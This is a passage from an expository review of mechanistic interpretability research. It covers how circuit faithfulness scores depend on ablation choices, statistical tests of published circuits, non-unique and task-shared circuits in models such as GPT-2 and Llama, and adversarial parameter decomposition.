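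Even sufficiency has no single correct score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they distinguished between token positions.

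The team then rescored the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The original score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads, treating each token position separately. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the positions stayed separate. This was worrying because the original account describes connections at particular positions, which that version tests most directly. Scores fell when activations were replaced with those from one corrupted prompt rather than an average over many, and also when positions were ignored. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

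The score also depends on whether the prompts are combined before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 / 4.1, or 98%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. The first score is close to 100% even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

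Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer to show why no single ablation method is the right one. A compiler had turned a short program into the model's weights, so the correct circuit was known in advance. At every token, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Patching in activations from another prompt leaves this information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge seem essential. Earlier work had used the zero-ablation circuit to grade three automatic methods that rely on patching, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead graded edge-based versions of the methods against the patching circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

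The choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task, as is the choice of corrupted prompt. With zero ablation, for example, a circuit for the indirect object task also has to include the parts that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word.

### Formal tests of six published circuits

Also in 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the claims of sufficiency, necessity and minimality into statistical tests:

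- **Equivalence** tests sufficiency. On a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. The team allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so the circuit has to score higher on 40 to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence** tests necessity. With the circuit ablated, the performance of the remaining parts should have no statistical relation to that of the full model.
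- **Minimality** compares each edge with edges that are probably irrelevant. The team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. It repeated this 10,000 times for the larger circuits. Roughly speaking, an edge of the original circuit passes if removing it matters more than removing 90% of these additions.

The team applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known, and researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models.

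| Task | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | compiled transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in a Python docstring | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

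A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail the equivalence test, while one that scored 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass, so failing doesn't show that a circuit is a poor approximation. Passing the equivalence or independence test could also mean that the test had too little data to detect a real difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

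They also ran easier tests, which compared the circuits with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, which is good evidence that they aren't arbitrary. For all four hand-found circuits, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the same number of edges from outside it. However, damage was an unreliable measure of necessity. Patching activations from corrupted prompts into only the GPT-2 circuits did more damage than patching them into the entire model, though this didn't happen with zero ablation.

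Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove about half the edges of GPT-2's later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in its indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Every head in the indirect object circuit had passed its discoverers' minimality test, but that test let them remove other heads first, so backup heads could pass. Shi and colleagues instead removed edges from the intact circuit.

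### Several explanations for the same network

None of these tests shows whether a circuit is the only one that would pass. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network in the same sense. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

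Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A". These two give the same output for every input but have different intermediate steps, so a researcher might hope to find out which one a network uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings. They also tried the opposite strategy, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested these neurons by swapping their activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms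 passed this test perfectly, with a combined total of 159 possible placements in the network.

The numbers are large partly because a neuron's activation is continuous, while a logic gate's output has only two possible values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if the cutoff is 0.2 and "and" if it is 0.6, so both readings fit the same activations.

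As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, since a circuit didn't have to be minimal to count. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still leaves more than one explanation. The networks are also far simpler than language models. The team accepts this, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

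Evidence from a language model came the following year, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for several circuits that do the indirect object task. They gave each edge a learned on-off switch and penalized reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. With all other edges zero-ablated, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. Ablating either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

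These results show that the circuit is not unique by the usual tests, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-2 has two separate mechanisms for the task. Ablating the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, yet the model fails. The second circuit evidently works when the rest of the model is off, but not without the shared edges when the rest of the model is running. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active in normal operation, but their tests show only that each can do the task alone.

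Circuits can also differ without a penalty. In 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits had 987 edges on average, but only 20 edges appeared in every run. Adding the penalty reduced the common edges to 11. Three of these 11 edges, on their own, gave the right name 86.7% of the time. They lead from the input through the first MLP block to a late attention head, and then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

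The late head is one of the original circuit's negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to. The three-edge circuit omits the connections that would steer the head's attention. A plausible explanation is that the head attends to every word about equally and so lowers the score of the repeated name twice. That would usually give the right answer without most of the steps in the published account.

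Stricter requirements narrow the range of possible circuits. Using another pruning method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined edges under the first requirement and 34% under the second. Much of the disagreement between circuits therefore seems to arise because the task metric is so easy to satisfy.

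### What changes when the prompts vary

A circuit can also be faithful because it combines several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. Each circuit had 5% of the model's edges.

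| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone, so no one could have detected the mixture from its scores. Ninety-eight percent of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

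The researchers then tested whether the same thing can happen within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with the passive instead of the active voice. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

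| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on both variants in fewer than a third of the pairs. Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

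The paper proposes sorting prompts before looking for circuits. The method calculates how important each edge is for each prompt, groups prompts with similar results, and finds a circuit for each group. In all seven of the clearest pairs, the grouping separated most examples of the two variants. The resulting circuits divided the work clearly in four of the seven pairs, while random groups gave a visible division in two. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping. The method finds candidates for separate mechanisms, which a researcher still has to test.

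In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only the vocabulary of the prompts and got a more reassuring result. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training text, and added a mixed set as a control. Five Pythia models, five vocabulary conditions and three sets of prompts per condition gave 75 circuits.

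Most of the difference in edges between the circuits for rare and common words came from the search, not from separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The team then added the edges unique to one band to the edges shared by all five conditions. In the same model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the other bands. Edges that served only rare words would have helped far less with common ones.

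In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the full circuits' performance. To check that its method could detect a real difference, the team also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorised pair. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules relied on separate parts, the method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

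This partly answers the worry about uniqueness. Two circuits with different edges may be incomplete samples of one mechanism, so a researcher should test each on the other's prompts before drawing conclusions from the difference. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur also helps. Makou and colleagues found more overlap between circuits than Chen and colleagues did, perhaps because their search required circuits to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

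But the result doesn't show that every task has one mechanism. Makou and colleagues varied the words and kept the prompt's structure fixed. They replicated their main result on subject–verb agreement, again by varying word frequency. The transfer failures came instead from changes such as the number of people or the position of the item in question. The two papers' results agree where they overlap, since all nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred in both directions. Makou and colleagues' result also doesn't settle which algorithm the shared mechanism carries out, which is the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

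Their work also shows that a lenient test can make a circuit look much more accurate than its edges alone would be. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit that consists of particular edges should therefore pass with only those edges intact.

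### Where in the prompt a circuit works

Makou and colleagues did not test whether the circuits differ at particular token positions. Most automatic methods add up an edge's effects over all positions, then keep or drop the edge at all of them. Haklay and colleagues found that summing lets opposite effects cancel and can also exaggerate an edge's importance. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten positions scores 10, while an edge with an effect of 5 at a single position scores only 5, even though it may carry the decisive step. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, ranking edges by their largest effect at any one position instead of by the sum changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges. Using different samples of prompts with the same ranking method changed only 3.6%.

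They therefore scored each edge separately at each position, including the links through which attention heads move information between positions. This is simple when all prompts have the same length, but "war" and "Black Plague" differ in token count. To compare such prompts, the method divides each one into labelled spans, such as the event and its starting year, and treats each span as one position. A language model can write and apply the labels. When the team also told it which tokens most influenced the model under study, the circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

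The position-aware circuits reproduced the full model's top token with far fewer edges, and with orders of magnitude fewer in the later-year task. They are also more specific hypotheses, which makes them easier to refute. For instance, the published circuit for Python docstrings specifies the positions where its heads act. When Miller and colleagues restricted it to those positions, its scores dropped, which suggests that its heads also contribute significantly at other positions. However, the labelled spans have to come in the same order in every prompt, so active and passive versions of a sentence need separate analyses.

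### Other models and other stages of training

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another, and it isn't obvious what would count as the same circuit. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 3 in one model need not correspond to head 3 in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. They can have the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar time in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

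Trott tested two of these, timing and depth, on attention heads that attend to the preceding token. Such heads are part of the standard mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. For a text of n tokens, a head's score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when processing token i. Trott calculated this for four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. There were nine versions of each size, trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

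Strong heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve depending only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score in each model. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and reached higher scores. The depth of the heads varied more than their timing, especially between sizes. A claim about when such a head develops is thus more likely to hold for another model than a claim about which layer contains it. But this is a favourable case, since the behaviour is simple and the models are closely related. The score also measures only where a head attends, not what it does for the model.

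*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* had already found a similar pattern for whole circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms stayed stable over training while the heads carrying them out changed. The bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, where one head took over from another during training, fits this pattern. More training may therefore make a list of components out of date, even if the description of what they do still holds.

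### What a well-tested circuit supports

At most, the tests show that the circuit's parts are enough to reproduce the chosen metric to within a stated error, and that ablating them does more damage than ablating equally many other parts. If the circuit also passes the minimality test, each part is needed. These conclusions are specific to the model, stage of training, task distribution and ablation used, because changing any of these can change the result. They are also about *a* circuit for the task, not *the* circuit, unless a determined search for alternatives has failed.

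A claim about the algorithm needs evidence from the full model with nothing ablated. The accounts of the indirect object circuit and the nested-list circuit each predicted mistakes that the full model then made. Such predictions exclude only the algorithms that predict something different, but they also test the account on prompts that the researchers didn't use to find the circuit.

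## Does each task have a circuit of its own?

Tests of sufficiency and necessity compare a circuit with the rest of the model on one task, so they don't show whether the same components also belong to the circuit for an unrelated task. Such overlap affects coverage, the share of a model's computation that an explanation accounts for. If circuits for ten tasks each contain 10% of the model's components, together they include every component if none overlap, but only 10% if all ten circuits are the same. Explaining another task therefore accounts for more of the model's computation only if its circuit is distinct from the others, or if someone works out what the shared components do in all the tasks.

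Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model handled every task in its own way, having a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. They hoped instead to find a fairly small number of building blocks that serve many tasks.

### Similar tasks with similar circuits

Merullo and colleagues first reproduced the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model in which Wang and colleagues had found it. They then traced the circuit for a second task in the same model, whose prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. In both tasks the model has to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

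The two circuits contain 32 different attention heads, and 25 of these belong to both. Dividing the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either gives the Jaccard overlap:

overlap(A, B) = (parts in both A and B) / (parts in A or B or both)

The overlap here is 25/32, or 0.78. If two circuits of 20 heads share half their heads, their overlap is only 10/30, or 0.33, because together they contain 30 different heads.

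The same heads copy names in one task and colours in the other. The circuits differ mainly in the input these mover heads receive from other heads. In the name task, three inhibition heads direct the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads give them information about which object the question refers to.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced these heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The size of the gain is weak evidence of a shared method, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The response of the later mover heads is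 better evidence, because they paid less attention to the wrong colours after the inhibition heads were changed, as the account of the name task predicts.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more similar tasks: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, the same three heads contributed most to linking the steps in all three tasks. One detects neighbouring members of a sequence, one passes this information to the last token, and one promotes the next member. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the 80 to 90 heads of any of the three circuits also made the model get 92 to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions wrong, compared with 20 to 33% when 100 random heads were ablated. They concluded that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits.

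Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string and looked for circuits made of individual activations. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it by one place overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, while random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.09. The circuits for repeating and reversing a string had 6% and 0% accuracy on the "echo" task, which repeats only the last symbol. When combined, they had 78% accuracy on that task but became worse at their original ones.

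### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani object that such results don't separate two explanations for overlap. Tasks may share parts because the model solves them by the same method, or because no task works without those parts. Two recipes may both need an oven without having anything else in common. A third, unrelated task can tell the explanations apart:

| Test | If similar tasks A and B share a method | If every task needs the shared parts |
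|---|---|---|
| Compare the circuits for A and B | They overlap | They overlap |
| Compare them with the circuit for unrelated task C | Much less overlap | About as much overlap |
| Ablate the parts that A and B share, and test C | Little damage | Heavy damage |

Random heads are a weaker control because the shared heads should matter more than random ones under either explanation. The arithmetic failures in Llama-2-7B could therefore mean that the sequence heads do arithmetic, or that the model can't do much without them. Lan and colleagues had a better comparison in GPT-2 small, where the indirect object circuit scored below zero on all three sequence tasks. This shows that not just any circuit can continue a sequence, but it leaves open whether the shared sequence heads also matter for other tasks.

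As a partial control, Merullo and colleagues also traced two less similar tasks in GPT-2 Medium, completing a later year and naming a country's capital. Only 17 to 25% of the components in these circuits also belonged to the name circuit, which seems far below the 78% overlap between the name and colour circuits. However, at least half of the components in the two control circuits are MLP blocks, which the researchers left out when they traced the name and colour circuits. Counting attention heads alone, the name circuit contains 3 of the 9 heads in the year circuit and 4 of the 7 in the capitals circuit, compared with 25 of the 28 in the colour circuit. The similar tasks still share more, but the contrast is smaller than in the published percentages.

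A model can use the same method for two tasks without using the same heads. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output in the name task were also in the top ten for the colour task. In GPT-2 XL, the two top tens had no heads in common, though several heads from the name task still acted as mover heads in both tasks. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job.

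Overlap is also a poor guide to whether the circuit for one task can perform another. Mondorf and colleagues ran the circuit for copying a string on prompts that asked for the string's ends to be swapped. The two tasks' circuits overlap by 0.37. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 over the whole output, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different results. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the circuits for questions about the third and eighth items in a list overlap by 0.46. The third-item circuit fell 54 percentage points short on questions about the eighth item, while the eighth-item circuit fell only 12 points short on questions about the third. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this difference.

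*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore measures the two properties separately, as the overlap between the edges of two tasks' circuits and as the faithfulness of one task's circuit on the other task's prompts. Even when a circuit transfers, the reason can be that the two tasks share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both require a yes-or-no answer, and notes that parts useful in both may combine the evidence or merely process the answer.

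### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani compared six tasks, some closely related and some not:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- identifying the indirect object
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- answering easy multiple-choice science questions
- answering hard ones

The experiments used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and were repeated with two kinds of unit, whole components and single MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching. Both methods multiply the change in a part's activation by a gradient, but relevance patching needs only one backward pass. It treats as constants the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and the factor by which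 each neuron's nonlinearity scales its input.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the highest-scoring 10% of units formed that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. To measure consistency, the team calculated how much of each prompt's circuit the task circuit covers:

reuse = average over prompts of [(units in both the prompt circuit and the task circuit) / (units in the prompt circuit)]

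If a prompt's circuit has 20 units and 16 of them belong to the task circuit, reuse for that prompt is 80%.

To measure specificity, the team ablated each circuit and tested the model on 200 new prompts:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated) − (average accuracy lost on it when each of the other five circuits is ablated)

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 45 points on average. Then only 5 points of the drop are specific to the addition circuit.

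| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra accuracy lost compared with ablating random parts, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's component circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The task's own circuit would still pass as necessary by the usual standard, because ablating it does far more damage than ablating random parts of the same number and type. The gaps changed little with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, except that neuron circuits became somewhat more specific.

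The EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. Circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their components. Two random circuits, each with 10% of the model's components, would overlap by about 0.05. The two scoring methods, applied to the same task, gave component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method changed a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did.

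Consistency also changes with training. In OLMo-2-1B, components that appeared in at least 95% of a task's prompt circuits made up 44 to 67% of the average prompt circuit during the first 32 billion training tokens, but no more than 26% for most of the later training. Having few components to choose from therefore does not by itself guarantee high reuse in component circuits.

### What the component circuits share

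In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, where heads commonly attend when they have no information to move. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in an addition or the names in an indirect object prompt. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels. These roles are general, which supports the view that the circuits overlap because every task needs some of the same parts. Li and Subramani examined the roles of only the heads and left the MLP blocks to future work.

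The choice of unit makes some of the overlap almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 24, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. If the blocks score higher than the heads, every circuit consists almost entirely of MLP blocks, whatever the task. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 22/26, or about 0.85. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logic and for indirect objects were identical. The choice of unit can't explain the whole result, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contain more attention heads and overlap less, but their specificity gaps are also close to zero.

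Addition is the main exception. The team split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit, using only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage in every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. These parts could plausibly be the late MLP blocks that turn two numbers into their sum. In the Gemma models, the highest-scoring 1% of components for addition lie mostly in the last few layers, while those for other tasks lie earlier. So a component circuit can isolate something specific to a task, but for the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive parts damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

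### Why smaller units give the opposite result

Superposition is one possible explanation for why the circuits overlap more when measured in blocks than in neurons. Two tasks may use different features that the same MLP block computes. Their circuits would then overlap completely at the block level but might share few neurons. Consistent with this, the neuron circuits overlap by at most 0.19 in any model, except for the easy and hard science questions. The shared blocks may therefore compute different things for different tasks, so the overlap doesn't show that all of their computation is general-purpose.

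A model can use the same method across prompts even when it reuses few neurons. The same attention head can copy the name in every indirect object prompt, while a neuron that responds to "Mary" helps only when that name appears. Li and Subramani found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B when they built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across indirect object prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

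Features mostly behaved like neurons, with similar specificity and much less consistency than components. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits had the advantage of being smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. This evidence comes from one model and one family of autoencoders, which left up to 53% of the variation in a layer's activations unexplained.

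A small, fixed set of neurons can still work well on a narrow task. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement that had near-perfect faithfulness on new sentences from the same templates. Ablating it removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. This does not necessarily conflict with the 3.9% reuse that Li and Subramani found, because the two studies measured different things. Li and Subramani's circuit for a single prompt contains roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. If 1,000 out of 25,000 recur across prompts, reuse is only 4%, but those 1,000 may account for much of the model's performance on the task. Agreement is also an unusually uniform task, because every prompt depends on the same choice between singular and plural.

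Arora and colleagues found some consistency in a less uniform task as well. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From the 257 neurons their method selected for this question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. They then changed the strength of a single neuron from the capital group across 50 such questions with varying cities and states. In most cases, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, so the neuron had a similar role in many prompts.

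Smaller units, such as neurons, make it easier to tell tasks apart but leave more parts to explain. The readable account of the Dallas question covers fewer than a tenth of the neurons in its circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Reuse as a way to generalise

The lack of specificity counts against circuits only if each task should have its own. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that training instead favours operations that a model can apply to many tasks, such as finding an item in the prompt and linking it to another. A model could combine these reusable operations to handle a new task, which would be difficult for a model with a separate mechanism for every task. On this view, the shared parts are worth studying in their own right, and one good explanation of them would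 help explain how the model performs every task that uses them.

The colour experiment gives this view some support, since knowledge of the inhibition heads from one task correctly predicted their effect in another. How specific to a task the components seem also depends on which ones researchers count. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studies a class of attention heads that it calls lexical task heads. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same in two styles of prompt, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. This is compatible with the low specificity of whole circuits, which include every high-scoring component, whatever its function.

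Evidence for a reusable operation must show that a part does the same thing in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head's role can change with the task. The head may respond to different facts in the prompt, or its output may affect later parts differently. Researchers have checked such roles for some attention heads, but they still have to establish whether each of the 14 MLP blocks common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B performs the same operation in every task or a different one in each.

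## How much of the computation behind one prediction does a small circuit contain?

A circuit can reproduce a model's answer even if it leaves out most of the parts the model used, because the effects of the omitted parts may cancel. Suppose three parts determine the right answer's logit lead over its closest rival. Part A adds 2 to the lead, part B adds 5 and part C subtracts 5. A circuit containing only part A then gives the same lead of 2 as all three parts together.

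| Parts left on | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| A and B | 7 |
| A and C | −3 |

Ablating B and C together changes nothing, so A looks like the whole circuit and gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1. But ablating only C raises the lead to 7, and ablating only B makes the model prefer the wrong answer. The usual sufficiency test can't detect these effects because it ablates everything outside the circuit at once.

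Whether B and C belong in the explanation depends on the explanation's purpose. They don't affect this answer as long as they cancel out, but they matter when combining explanations of different prompts. If the circuit for a second prompt contained B but not C, the combined circuit of A and B would give a lead of 7 on the first prompt instead of 2. Editing C for an unrelated reason would also change this prediction, and nobody could foresee that from an explanation containing only A.

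### Splitting the weights into pieces

In May 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a method that searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls it adversarial parameter decomposition. It starts from the model's weights and splits each weight matrix W into parameter subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix made from two vectors, u and v. Given an input x, it calculates v · x, which measures how strongly x points along v, and outputs u multiplied by that number. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. A remainder term makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and W. The team keeps this term small and always treats it as unimportant.

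The next step is to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance, g, at each token. A value of 1 means that ablating the subcomponent would change the model's output, while a value of 0 means that ablating it, fully or partly, should have no effect. A separate neural network, several times larger than the model, predicts these values from the model's activations. Training penalises high values, which keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

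The method then tests these estimates by scaling each subcomponent by a factor m:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is also 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, m equals r, so the subcomponent can have any strength from zero to full. If g is 0.6, m can't fall below 0.6.

Stochastic ablation picks every r at random. Adversarial ablation uses gradients to adjust the values of r step by step, moving the output as far as possible from the original. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together so that the output changes little under both kinds of ablation.

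In the example with three parts, suppose only A counts as important. The lead is then 2 + 5b − 5c, where b and c are the factors for B and C. With random factors, the lead averages 2 and the answer is wrong about 18% of the time. An adversary would choose b = 0 and c = 1, for a lead of −3. The gap between random and worst-case ablation grows with the number of parts. With 50 pairs of parts, where one part of each pair adds 0.5 and the other subtracts 0.5, random factors would typically shift the lead by about 1.4, but the worst choice would lower it by 25. In practice, when the team trained with stochastic ablation alone, an adversary could still make the output worse than random.

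The adversary also rules out explanations that only memorise the model's outputs. Someone could invent a separate piece of weights for each training prompt, design it to give the model's output on that prompt, and mark it as important only there. With all the other pieces off, each piece would perfectly reproduce the model's output on its prompt without showing how the model works. The explanation would fail once the adversary switched on pieces made for other prompts.

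The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which it had trained on general text. The method split the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the embedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was not negligible. On average, the model used 205 of the live subcomponents per token, or 2.1%.

### Six subcomponents or 150

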